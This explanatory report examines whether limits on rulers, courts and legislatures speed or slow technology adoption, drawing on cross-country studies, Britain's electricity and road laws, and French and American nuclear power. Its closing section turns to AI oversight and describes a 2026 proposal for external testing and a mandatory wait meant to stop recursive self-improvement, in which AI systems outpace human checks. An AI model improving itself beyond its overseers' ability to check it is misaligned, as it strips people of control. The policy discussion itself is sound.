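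## What do two centuries of data from many countries show?

Belgium's parliament built a railway while Württemberg's protected the guilds, and a few cases can't show which was more typical. Statistical studies comparing dozens of countries over long periods suggest that telephones and electricity spread slightly faster where rulers faced more vetoes. But in rich countries, stronger legislatures were associated with less use of new technologies that threatened a large existing industry, which is closer to what critics of the institutionalist account would expect.

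### Telephones and power stations

Henisz tested whether people are less willing to invest where a ruler can easily change the rules. He studied telephone networks and power stations because, like canals, they are hard to move, and he compared over a hundred countries using his political constraint index.

He began with first use. For each year he estimated the chance that a country would adopt the technology, given its score on the index, its region, whether it was a colony, and how long ago the first country had adopted it. These are his estimates for an independent African country:

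| Technology and years since the first adoption anywhere | Average constraints | Constraints one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones, 10 years | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Telephones, 25 years | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Electricity, 10 years | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Electricity, 25 years | 25.8% | 43.7% |

One standard deviation is 0.25 points, about the gap between a country with no parliament and Guyana in 1990, where the president's party held most of the seats. So even a fairly weak legislature seems to triple a country's chance of getting telephones. Adding the index also reduced the model's average error in predicting when each country adopted a technology, from 16.3 to 13.1 years for telephones and from 9.2 to 7.6 years for electricity.

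The dates are too poor to support this result. The most obvious mistake is the date of 1964 for Russia's first telephones. In the data, thirteen countries from Mexico to Argentina all get their first telephones in 1913, and eight former French colonies in Africa all get theirs in 1959. Bangladesh has none until 1972, the year after it became independent. Germany appears twice, with telephones in 1888 and then, as West Germany, in 1947. Costa Rica's electricity starts in 1950, although San José had electric street lights in 1884.

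Countries that constrained their rulers have wrong dates too. Switzerland has one of the highest scores on the index, and its date is 1900, twenty years after Zurich's first telephone exchange. But the errors are generally larger for colonies and new states, which mostly score 0 and often had no separate statistics until around independence. Henisz's adjustment for colonies only partly corrects this. The index could therefore predict when a country's figures begin even if limits on rulers had no effect on the adoption of telephones.

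The model also counts each adoption many times. A country that got telephones in 1883 counts as a non-adopter through 1882 and as an adopter in every later year, up to the 1990s. More than half of the 13,859 observations for telephones come from countries that already had them. If a dictator introduced telephones in 1920 and the country elected a parliament in 1950, the model gains decades of observations that pair telephones with a constrained ruler. It therefore comes closer to measuring whether countries with constrained rulers have telephones than whether they got them early. The model also leaves out income.

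Henisz's study of growth after first use is more convincing. It covers up to 129 countries for as many as 119 years and controls for income, the number of telephones a country already had, events that affected every country in a given year, and lasting differences between countries. A rise of 0.25 on the index was associated with growth that was faster by 0.2 percentage points a year for telephones per person and 0.4 points for electricity. Both figures come from the 1999 draft, and the version published in 2002 has the same overall conclusion.

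These effects are small. Henisz calculates that after fifty years they would add up to about 10% more telephones and 21% more electricity. The telephone figure is too high, because in the same model a country with more telephones per person adds new ones more slowly. Allowing for this reduces the gap to 5 or 6%. By comparison, rich countries in the 1990s had more than ten times as many telephones per person as most of Africa. Henisz regards his estimates as a minimum, because limits on rulers may also raise income, which the model holds constant. That is fair, but it depends on a separate claim about growth.

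Later data allow better controls. In *The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment* (2001), Henisz and Zelner studied 147 countries from 1960 to 1994 and again found that checks on the executive affected how fast telephone networks grew. However, Henisz reports that a 1999 paper he wrote with Zelner found that constraints encouraged investment in electricity only where industrial users were serious competitors for political influence.

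One explanation fits the hold-up problem. Once a power station is built, factories that use a lot of power have good reason to lobby for lower prices, and veto players can protect the station's owners by refusing to change the terms. If nobody is pressing the government to cut prices, veto players have less to block and make little difference to investors.

State ownership is harder to fit into the theory, because many states built their own networks and had no private investors to reassure. Henisz argues that managers of state-owned companies also respond to political risk, because they too want income they can control. His model doesn't separate private networks from state-owned ones, so it can't show whether he is right.

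### Paying to block a rival

Even with better controls, countries with strong parliaments may differ from others in ways the data don't measure. Comin and Hobijn avoid much of this problem by comparing different technologies within the same country. They ask whether politics matters more for a technology that threatens an existing industry than for one that doesn't.

In the model, a canal company knows that a railway is coming. It can pay the legislature to regulate railways so heavily that customers stay with the canal for one more period. After that, railways become cheap enough to win customers under any rules. The company will therefore pay no more than the profit from that one extra period.

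The legislators will accept a payment C if it is at least 2b(1 − β) + S. Here b is the value of one period in office, and there are two periods left. β is the weight they can still put on that future after passing the regulation, which is below 1 in a democracy because voters may remove them. S is the cost of getting round courts or other bodies. Suppose a period in office is worth 10 and the canal company would earn 8 from the delay:

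| Legislators' position | β | S | Lowest payment they accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe from voters, weak courts | 1 | 3 | 3 | the company pays and the railway comes late |
| Exposed to voters, weak courts | 0.7 | 3 | 9 | no deal, and the railway comes on time |
| Safe from voters, strong courts | 1 | 9 | 9 | no deal, and the railway comes on time |

If a new technology is vastly better than the old one, customers will buy it despite the regulation, so nobody pays to obstruct it. Politics should therefore affect a technology's spread only when an older technology can compete with it.

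Comin and Hobijn tested this on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. They sorted the technologies by how much each one improved on what came before it. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so it had no close predecessor. The telephone was at most about three times as fast as the telegraph, so the telegraph was its close predecessor. Freight railways had a close predecessor only in countries with canals.

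They also made a shorter list of technologies whose predecessors were expensive businesses to enter. A few large telegraph companies can organise a lobby more easily than hundreds of small newspapers, so the shorter list includes the telephone but not radio.

Comin and Hobijn look at whether democracy makes a bigger difference to one group of technologies, such as telephones, than to another, such as telegrams. This comparison removes many rival explanations. Rich democracies might have more of everything, but then they should have more telegrams as well as more telephones. For wealth or culture to produce the same pattern, it would have to favour telephones, steamships, lorries and every other technology in the first group over those in the second. Comin and Hobijn also allow for income, schooling and electricity production.

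The paper's sorting of technologies is open to dispute. By its own figures, a personal computer cut the cost of typing by 56%, a smaller gain than the telephone's. Yet the paper puts the computer among technologies with no close predecessor, because the computer could also do new things. Industrial robots are in the same group, even though they replace workers and trade unions are an obvious lobby against them.

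### Elections helped, strong legislatures did not

Only one of Comin and Hobijn's four measures of politics is mainly about limits on an executive. It is a rating of the legislature from 0 to 3. At 0 there is no legislature, and at 1 it is usually a rubber stamp. At 2 the executive is clearly more powerful than the legislature. At 3 the legislature has real independence, which typically includes power over taxes and spending and the ability to override vetoes.

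The democracy score, from 0 to 10, comes from Polity and covers much more than limits on the executive. A third measure records whether the armed forces run the government, which concerns who rules rather than the limits on their power. The last rates how efficient the courts are, but it applies ratings from 1980–83 to the whole period, so it can't reflect any improvement in a country's courts over that time.

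The next table shows how much a technology's use changes with each measure, based on the results for the shorter list. For most of the technologies, a value of 0.10 means a difference of about 10%.

| Change in politics | Technologies with a large established rival | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of democracy | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Legislature one step stronger | −0.21 | +0.14 |
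| Military government | −0.72 | +0.16 |
| Courts one point more efficient | +0.13 | +0.05 |

A stronger legislature is associated with about a fifth less use of technologies that have a large established rival. This fits poorly with North and Weingast's expectation that a parliament with power over the king would help investors. Comin and Hobijn predicted it because, in their model, the legislature takes bribes to protect established technologies, and a legislature that answers to nobody can accept smaller bribes. But their measure gives its top score to legislatures that can overrule the executive, which is also the kind of check that institutionalists recommend.

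The finding about legislatures is also the most robust. In their most demanding test, Comin and Hobijn accounted for each country's usual level of use of both groups of technologies, so that only changes within a country over time remained. The effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer clearly different from zero, while the effect of the legislature hardly changed.

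The results favor democracy mostly in relative terms. Under the model, elections should make no difference to the use of technologies without a close rival, yet more democratic countries used about 10% less of them for each point on the democracy scale. They used only slightly more of the technologies with rivals. Comin and Hobijn treat the first result as irrelevant to their test, which compares the two groups of technologies. That is legitimate, but they haven't shown that democracies adopt faster overall.

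The coefficients imply that if a reform raised a country's democracy score by five points and its legislature score by one step, its use of technologies would fall. The fall would be smaller for technologies with a large rival (about 0.11) than for other technologies (0.36).

The sample also limits what the study can show about absolute rulers. All 23 countries eventually became rich. The sample excludes China, the main example of a canal lobby delaying railways, as well as Russia, India and all of Latin America. Military governments make up about 2% of the observations, so the result for them depends on a few countries.

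### Japan's telephones under military rule

Comin and Hobijn illustrate their argument with Japan between 1932 and 1945, when the armed forces dominated the government. Established firms held back more modern competitors by using a law on "major industries", which let the government limit how much firms in a listed industry could produce. In cotton spinning, the tightest limits fell on the newest spindles. In cement, a few firms with modern machinery left the industry's cartel to expand. The cartel complained, and in December 1934 the minister of commerce and industry agreed to force those firms to accept the cartel's limits.

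Japanese firms had learned from foreign partners how to make telephone equipment. The electrical company NEC, for example, had partnered with the overseas arm of the American manufacturer Western Electric. Once the Japanese firms had nearly caught up, they lobbied for limits on foreign ownership and investment. Comin and Hobijn argue that these limits stopped telephones from improving but did not harm telegraphs, which Japanese firms had already mastered.

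One study compares Japan with France. The number of telegrams per person in France peaked around 1920, then fell as people switched to the telephone. In Japan it did not fall during the 1930s. According to the study, Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person just before the military took control, but then fell behind and did not catch up again until 1960.

Military rule doesn't explain the timing very well, since Japan's elected politicians were evidently willing to shelter old industries too. In 1930, under a civilian cabinet, the railway ministry was already planning to control buses and lorries to protect its trains. The law on major industries dates from 1931, and the government added cotton spinning to the list that December, before the military period began.

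War could also explain the telephone gap. Japan was fighting in China from 1937, which diverted metal and equipment to the armed forces, and Allied bombing later wrecked much of the telephone network, so a slow recovery after 1945 is weak evidence about the effect of lobbying in 1932.

It is also unclear who was defending the telegraph. The Japanese state ran both the telegraph and the telephone service, so no separate telegraph company stood to lose customers. The lobbying came from Japanese equipment makers who wanted to keep out foreign competitors. The case is therefore better evidence of a military government protecting domestic firms than of the owners of an old technology blocking a new one.

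### Competition between states

Rulers may adopt new technology because they fear other states, whatever limits they face at home. This fear seems to have pushed Prussia and Japan to modernise. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, look for the same effect in data on 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

In their model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from it offer the government money or votes to hold it back, while consumers offer support to let it in. Both groups also want the country to be safe. If a dispute breaks out with a much stronger or weaker state, one side backs down. If the two states are evenly matched, they may fight, and better technology could decide who wins. So when power is spread more evenly among states, even these firms have less reason to oppose the technology.

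Milner and Solstad measure how unevenly power is spread among states, using each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. The score is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. Five states with 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% of the total would score 0.32, close to the historical average.

In an average year, use of a technology per person grew by 4.26%. When the concentration of power was one standard deviation lower, it grew by about 5.6%. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but adoption did not help predict concentration.

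Domestic politics mattered too. Each extra point on the 21-point Polity scale was associated with growth about 0.1 percentage points faster, so moving from full autocracy to full democracy would add roughly two percentage points a year. By comparison, moving from the most concentrated year to the least concentrated would add nearly seven. But Polity scores combine limits on the ruler with elections, so they can't show which of the two helped.

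The evidence on concentration is weaker than the 82,567 observations suggest, because every country has the same concentration score in any given year. That leaves only 188 years to compare, and many other things changed over that time. Adding the world's average democracy score cuts the estimated effect of concentration by about a third and raises the share of the variation that the model explains from 40% to 64%. Milner and Solstad get similar results after allowing for the Cold War, the aftermath of the world wars and the pace of invention, but controls can't account for everything that affected the whole world at once.

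In their Swedish example, the country's assembly, the Riksdag, had debated and rejected state money for railways for over twenty-five years. In the 1840s the king twice gave Count Adolf Eugene von Rosen permission to build, but von Rosen couldn't raise the capital. The Riksdag met a few weeks after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and soon agreed that the state should build the main lines. Supporters such as Johan August Gripenstedt, the future finance minister, compared railways to fortresses. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

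The Riksdag had the same powers before and after the war began, so a change in the limits on the king can't explain why Sweden first refused to pay for railways and then paid for them on a large scale. Fear of war is a plausible reason, though wartime demand for Swedish grain and timber may also have made railways easier to afford.

The explanation based on competition between states only partly conflicts with the institutionalist one, and both could be true. Milner and Solstad try to explain why many countries speed up adoption at the same time. Limits on rulers would show their effect in differences between countries in the same year, which Milner and Solstad don't try to explain.

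### Checks by parliament and checks by voters

The internet is a more recent test of whether rulers block a technology that threatens them. Helen Milner's *The Digital Divide* (2006) covers about 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. Democracies adopted the internet faster than autocracies, even after she allowed for income and other differences. The result fits the political-loser theory, since an autocrat has more to fear from people who can organise online. But the study doesn't separate the effect of elections from the effect of checks on the ruler.

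Alvarez Barreno tries to separate the effects of checks on the executive from those of electoral control, though on income and investment rather than on any technology. The main sample covers 156 countries between 1950 and 2020. A country counts as having a check if other institutions place at least substantial limits on its chief executive, and as having electoral control if it chooses the executive in a competitive election. The model controls for income in each of the previous four years, because countries often change their constitutions during a slump and then recover.

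Competitive elections were associated with higher income, but checks on rulers were not. A country that introduced competitive elections had income per person about 0.8% higher at first and 31% higher in the long run. Elections were also associated with higher school enrolment and tax revenue, and with fewer child deaths. Once Alvarez Barreno controlled for elections, checks had no clear effect on any of these outcomes.

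Investment showed the opposite pattern. As the theory of credible commitment predicts, checks raised investment as a share of national income, by about 2% at first and 9% in the long run, while elections made no difference. For a country that invests 23% of its income, the long-run effect would raise that share to about 25%.

Alvarez Barreno concludes that democracy promotes growth mainly through elections, but the estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a benefit from checks. In a standard growth model, 9% more investment would raise income by 4 or 5% in the long run. The study could easily miss a benefit of that size, because the plausible range for the long-run effect of checks on income runs from a loss of nearly a third to a gain of about a sixth. The estimated 31% gain from elections is also uncertain, with a plausible range from about zero to 60%. Both estimates depend heavily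 on the few countries that had strong checks without competitive elections.

For technology, this split suggests that checks should help most with privately financed networks and power stations, and elections more with technologies that need educated users or public money. Comin and Hobijn's results complicate this, because the legislature that reassures the owners of a new network can also protect the owners of the old one.

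| Study | What it compares | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henisz, first use | over 100 countries, from the invention of each technology | limits on rulers speed adoption, but only weakly | many dates show when statistics begin, and income is missing |
| Henisz, later growth | up to 129 countries over as many as 119 years | limits slightly speed the spread of telephones and electricity | small effect, with private and state networks mixed together |
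| Henisz and Zelner | telephones in 147 countries, 1960–1994 | checks on the executive affect how fast networks grow | begins decades after the technology arrived |
| Comin and Hobijn | 20 technologies in 23 countries, 1788–2001 | elections weaken vested interests, and strong legislatures help them | only rich countries, and some technologies are hard to classify |
| Milner and Solstad | 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries, 1820–2008 | competition between states speeds adoption, and democracy helps | only one measure of competition for the whole world each year |
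| Milner | the internet in about 190 countries, 1991–2001 | democracies adopt faster | does not separate elections from checks |
| Alvarez Barreno | 156 countries, 1950–2020 | checks raise investment, and elections raise income | does not measure the use of any technology |

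## Did elected governments delay electricity, motor cars and nuclear power?

A country can restrain its government and still regulate a technology almost out of use. For example, a parliament that stops a king from seizing a power station can still pass a law that makes power stations a bad investment. Such a law binds private companies rather than the government. Henisz's constraint index measures only limits on rulers, so Britain's score would not have changed when Parliament told engine drivers to keep below four miles an hour. Critics have accused Britain of regulating electric light and the motor car almost out of use, and the United States of doing the same to nuclear power.

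### Power stations at the price of scrap

By 1882 British and American inventors had working electric lamps, but a company in Britain needed permission to lay cables under a street. The Electric Lighting Act of that year let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, authorise a private company or a town council to supply a district. After 21 years the council could force the company to sell its works for the second-hand value of the plant, with nothing added for the profits the business was making.

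Earlier parliaments had given gas and water companies generous rights, which the companies used to overcharge, and Parliament was trying not to repeat that mistake. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows the House of Lords arguing over the purchase clause in August 1882, when the term was still 15 years. The Earl of Crawford said it "very nearly approached confiscation". The Earl of Kimberley answered that nobody could confiscate what did not yet exist. Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader, objected more convincingly that the companies would bear all the risk and the public would take the profits. A council could buy only the stations that succeeded, leaving the owners with the failures.

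Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge, then accepted 21 years as the maximum. According to Hansard, he had learned that some installations would cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and he doubted that 15 years would always be enough to justify the expense.

Suppose a power station costs 100, earns nothing for five years while its owners find customers, and then earns 12 a year. It is worth 10 as scrap, and investors discount future income at 5%.

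| When the town can buy | Value of the station | Value with a one-in-five chance of total failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 15 years | 77 | 62 |
| After 21 years | 105 | 84 |
| After 42 years | 158 | 127 |
| Never | 188 | 150 |

Over 21 years, the station barely covers its cost even if the investment is risk-free, and few people in 1882 thought electricity was. The clause also discourages later improvements, since a new generator bought in year 18 has only three years to pay for itself.

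The electric company faced the same problem as the canal owner, with a town council in place of the king. A council that wanted electric light could promise to treat the company fairly, but the Act let later councils buy the station for scrap value two decades later. The Crown could not have taken the station, but Parliament had created this risk through an open and proper vote.

The government also told investors that the terms might improve, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to wait. Lord Sudeley, who introduced the bill in the Lords, meant to be reassuring when he said the terms would have to change if they failed to encourage supply.

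By early 1888 the Board of Trade had granted companies 59 orders and five licences, and it knew of none that had been used. Hansard records that Lord Thurlow gave the Lords these figures and proposed a term of 42 years. Salisbury, by then prime minister, reminded the House that he had predicted this result. But he also defended the caution of 1882, because earlier parliaments had made promises to the London water companies that the government could not escape. Parliament had seen how expensive a binding promise could be, and in 1882 it overcorrected. The 42-year term became law in August 1888.

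### The law, the crash and the price of gas

Britain had about 25 central power stations in 1889, by one count, while the United States had almost 2,000 in 1891. The purchase clause is only one possible reason for the difference.

The largest British electrical company, Anglo-American Brush, wrecked its own finances in the same month that the Act passed. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) describes how it sold the right to use its lighting system to local companies, which had raised their money from the public. In August 1882 its directors paid out the cash it had collected as a special dividend of 100%, with bonuses for themselves. In December they asked shareholders for more money to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The shares collapsed, and investors lost interest in electricity generally.

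Electrical companies raised about £2.2 million in 1882, far more than those in any other country. They raised £171,000 in 1883 and £91,000 in 1886. The total recovered to £635,000 in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to amend the Act, and £745,000 in 1888. New supply companies raised £561,000 of the 1887 total, while new equipment makers raised only £28,000. This suggests that the purchase clause mattered, because it applied to suppliers. But equipment makers had also struggled to raise money since the crash, even though no town had the right to buy their factories. Kennedy and Delargy think the equipment makers' lack of capital did the lasting damage. When supply companies began to build in earnest, Britain had few firms that could equip them.

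Some companies got round the Act by hanging wires over roofs, since the councils' power came from their control of the streets. One such company started in Liverpool in 1883, and the council bought it in 1896 for £405,000. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that its shareholders earned 9.3% a year. The seventeen companies that councils bought before the First World War earned an average of 11.1%, weighted by size, and only one of these sales was compulsory. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that investors had little to fear from a forced sale. But most of these companies started after 1888, under the longer term, so their profits are weak evidence of what would have happened under the original, shorter term.

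The economist Ian Byatt favoured a third explanation, cheap gas. Shiman, in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, tested it by comparing prices. Gas cost about 80 cents per thousand cubic feet in London and $2.25 in New York. Higher coal and labour costs in New York accounted for only 21 cents of the difference. The rest was monopoly profit and waste, so New York's gas companies could have cut their prices to keep electricity out, but mostly they did not.

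Americans also accepted higher bills for better light. By 1885 New York was paying more than three times as much for electric street lamps as gas would have cost on the same streets. In London, the local authority in Chelsea received a bid for electric lighting that was twice its gas bill, and British cities generally went back to gas after trials in 1882.

Gas was cheap partly because of regulation. Parliament let gas companies pay dividends above 10% only if they cut their prices, which helped customers but made it harder for other kinds of lighting to compete. Councils also sold about a third of Britain's gas, so some councils that could obstruct an electric company were also competing with it.

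The Act probably did delay large power stations by several years, since suppliers could raise money again as soon as better terms looked likely. It can't explain all of Britain's lag behind the United States, because British cities were unwilling to pay for electric light even when a company offered it. The United States and Germany left the rules to local authorities, so a town could make the same mistake as Parliament without imposing it on the whole country.

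### The man with the red flag

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited engines on British roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for heavy steam engines, two decades before Carl Benz built his first petrol car in Germany. But the legal definition of a locomotive was so broad that the rules also covered cars.

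Popular histories usually blame the Act on lobbying, and railway companies certainly had a motive. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) says horse-carriage operators and railways campaigned for it. *The growth of motor traffic*, in the British planning report *Traffic in Towns*, says Parliament wanted to protect railways from steam coaches.

The people who wanted to use road engines seem to have accepted very strict rules in the bill to escape an unpredictable ban. An earlier law had allowed engines to travel at 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns, but it also let a minister restrict them at his discretion. According to Hansard, one speaker complained at the bill's second reading that so many people had appealed to the minister that steam traction on roads had almost stopped. The bill replaced the minister's power with fixed rules. Hansard also reports that its sponsors described it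 as a measure for "agricultural and other purposes", and that one opponent, a Mr Greenwood, tried to defeat it because he thought it would let engines run freely on narrow roads.

The flag mattered less by the time cars arrived. An Act of 1878 cut the distance the walker had to keep ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards and let local authorities decide whether he needed a flag (Worcester People and Places, *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles*, 2023). Benz's English agent exploited this by having his son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. The speed limit was the main obstacle, because few people would buy a car to travel at walking pace.

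In June 1895 the minister George Shaw Lefevre introduced a bill to exempt cars, telling the Commons that a petrol carriage had just won a race between Paris and Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour (Hansard). The government fell within a week, and its successor had to start again. Henry Chaplin, the next minister responsible, admitted that England was "greatly behind other countries" (Hansard). The new law, which took effect in November 1896, allowed light vehicles to travel at up to 14 miles an hour and let officials set a lower limit by regulation, without another Act. When one member proposed a maximum of 10, Chaplin replied that the subject was new and that more experience would help (Hansard).

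The old law clearly hurt British makers at the start. French firms were selling petrol cars by 1891, but British customers could not legally drive one at a useful speed until 1896. The law doesn't explain why the British industry stayed behind the French after that. The motoring pioneer John Montagu blamed unsound finance in a 1900 paper, according to Veteran Car Run's *An interesting read unsound finance*. The promoter Harry Lawson had raised £750,000 for one car company and put £500,000 of it into a syndicate whose patents Montagu considered nearly worthless. Investors in electricity had a very similar experience in 1882.

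Germany invented the petrol car and had no national law like Britain's Locomotive Acts. Yet by 1913 Britain was building roughly 34,000 motor vehicles a year, fewer than France's 45,000 but well ahead of Germany. If the Acts had done permanent harm, Britain should have trailed Germany too. They probably delayed British makers by about five years, when the world market was tiny.

### Reactors in France and the United States

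Parliament passed laws that hindered electric light and motor cars. American nuclear power was also hindered by limits on the government itself, because opponents could take the regulator to court.

In March 1974, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, France decided to build reactors on a huge scale. The programme became known as the Messmer plan, after Prime Minister Pierre Messmer. The National Assembly did not debate it until May 1975. The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), launched eighteen reactors of the same size within two years, and all were running by 1985. In the United States, private utilities chose among four reactor suppliers and about a dozen engineering firms, so hardly any two plants were alike.

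Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, compare what happened next.

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled reactors | 2 | 134 between 1970 and 1989 |
| Formal chances for the public to intervene in licensing | 1 | at least 6 |
| Time from order to operation, 1954 to 1979 | rose from 2 to 6 years | rose from just over 3 to almost 13 years |
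| Interest during construction, per kilowatt | $171 | $296 |

Delmas and Heiman argue that divided power and independent courts make a government's promises more believable, as political scientists had generally expected, but only until a strong opposition organises. In their model, policy lies on a line from pro-nuclear to anti-nuclear. The regulator proposes a position and the courts can move it, but only as far as Congress will tolerate without passing a new law. While Congress was united behind nuclear power, judges had little room to move policy. In the 1970s Congress became more sceptical and more divided. The division made it less likely to overrule a court, so judges could move policy further.

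The change began in 1971, when a federal court ruled that the regulator had not properly considered the environmental effects of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Lawsuits against the regulator rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982. The regulator responded with more rules, which gave opponents more procedures they could accuse it of violating. Even a lawsuit that failed could be expensive for a utility if it delayed a plant. A utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 10% pays $200 million in interest for every year that the plant stands idle.

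French opponents of nuclear power had no such route. Resources' *French Lessons* says the French public was even more hostile to nuclear power than the American public in the mid-1970s. Support fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978, and a demonstration in 1977 left one person dead and about a hundred injured. But the government never refused a licence. Local courts suspended construction permits twice, and France's highest administrative court restored both within six months.

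American utilities could also lose their money after completing a plant. State commissions set electricity prices and could refuse to let a utility recover, through those prices, spending they judged imprudent. Louisiana's commission did this to $1.4 billion spent on the River Bend reactor, and a court accepted that it could judge the utility's decision with hindsight. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham reactor, which never went into commercial operation because local and state officials refused to take part in planning an evacuation. The effect on investors was much the same as if an unconstrained ruler had closed the plant after it was built.

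The French case shows that a united government can build what it wants when opponents have no access to the courts. It is weaker evidence that private investors would have trusted that government with their money, because the state owned EDF and the government was therefore mostly making promises to itself.

### What the costs show

American utilities had economic reasons, unrelated to the courts, to stop ordering reactors. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made any ten-year project expensive. Ifri's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* (2004) questions the common view that the industry's troubles were mainly political.

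Costs also rose in France, where the government faced hardly any lawsuits. Arnulf Grubler calculated in 2010 that the last French reactors cost about three times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used the national auditor's figures in 2015 and found a much smaller increase. They attributed part of it to the larger and more complicated designs that EDF chose later. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared seven countries and found that American costs began to climb steeply with reactors started in the late 1960s, while South Korean costs fell over several decades. Lawsuits therefore can't be the only reason that reactors became expensive, though costs rose less in France than in the United States.

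A government that nobody can stop also keeps going when it is wrong. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power* points out that in 1976 the head of the French atomic energy commission predicted that the world would have 540 large fast-breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, by 2000. France built one, Superphénix, which ran badly and closed in the 1990s, and nobody ordered another of that size. American opponents of nuclear power stopped some plants that would have been useful, but they also kept utilities from finishing some that nobody needed.

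France lost its advantage after a long break in building reactors. In 2007, EDF began work on a new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, which it expected to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. *French Lessons* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that it took 17 years and more than €23 billion, and that the reactor had still not reached full power in November 2025. France was still a centralised state with a national electricity company, but it had lost many of the people who knew how to build reactors. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) argues that costs fall only with a large order book and a workforce that stays in practice. France planned to decide in 2026 whether to build six more reactors.

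### Accidents and trust

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but the regulator stopped issuing licences for a time and then ordered expensive changes to plants already under construction. American utilities had placed their last orders before the accident, so it can't have started the decline, but it made the decline much harder to reverse.

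Delmas and Heiman predicted that the French system would collapse quickly after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because the public had never had a say and would suddenly learn how much officials had kept from it. France has had no such accident, so the prediction is untested. When the Chernobyl cloud crossed Europe in 1986, French officials played down the risk and lost much public trust, but the reactors kept running.

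Elected governments elsewhere did abandon nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and the country closed its plants. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany set a date for closing every reactor, and the last three shut in 2023. China also paused approvals of new reactors after Fukushima, though no court or elected chamber could have forced the government to do so. It then resumed approvals, and by the start of 2026 it had nearly half of the reactors under construction worldwide.

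### When a decision comes too late

The timing of regulators' decisions was often a bigger problem than their strictness. American law used to require one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, will be worth 130 if it runs, and has a 75% chance of approval whether the regulator decides before or after construction. If the regulator decides before, the utility has a 75% chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses only the cost of applying, so it applies. If the regulator decides after, the utility must spend 100 for an expected return of 97.5, so it doesn't build.

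The British rules for electricity had a similar defect. A company could get permission in 1883 but would not know until 1904 whether the town meant to take over its business. The red-flag rules were harsh but predictable. Farmers and hauliers could work with them because a traction engine was useful even at walking pace, but the rules made a car pointless.

The United States changed its licensing rules in 1989 so that a utility could get one licence covering both construction and operation. The Vogtle plant in Georgia received licences for two new reactors under this process in 2012. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Most of the delay and extra cost came from an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, which simpler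 licensing could not fix. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The order addresses licensing delays, which were a smaller problem at Vogtle than construction delays.

A newly elected government can also reverse its predecessor's decisions. South Korea had built reactors quickly and cheaply under elected governments, but in 2017 it elected Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, as president. Moon paused construction of two partly built reactors and let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish them. The panel studied the arguments for several weeks and heard from both sides, and about 60% voted to finish the reactors. Moon still opposed nuclear power but accepted the result, and construction resumed within weeks.

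## Which lessons about rulers carry over to the oversight of AI?

A South Korean president could pause work on two partly built nuclear reactors, and American judges could delay finished ones. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, by contrast, still mostly decide for themselves what to train and when to release it. Anyone who applies the history of kings and parliaments to AI therefore has to decide who in AI corresponds to the king.

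The government is the obvious candidate for the role of ruler if the worry is that it could change the rules for AI companies whenever it liked. But most arguments about AI are over whether the government should regulate the companies, which would limit private firms rather than a ruler. The companies could also be the ruler, if control of AI gives them the sort of power that parliaments were supposed to check. Different parts of the historical record apply to these three readings, and two proposals from November 2026 mix them.

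### A speed limit and a compact

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for an American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, lists the plan's five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

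- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
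- Nobody could train or release models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

The wait is meant to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

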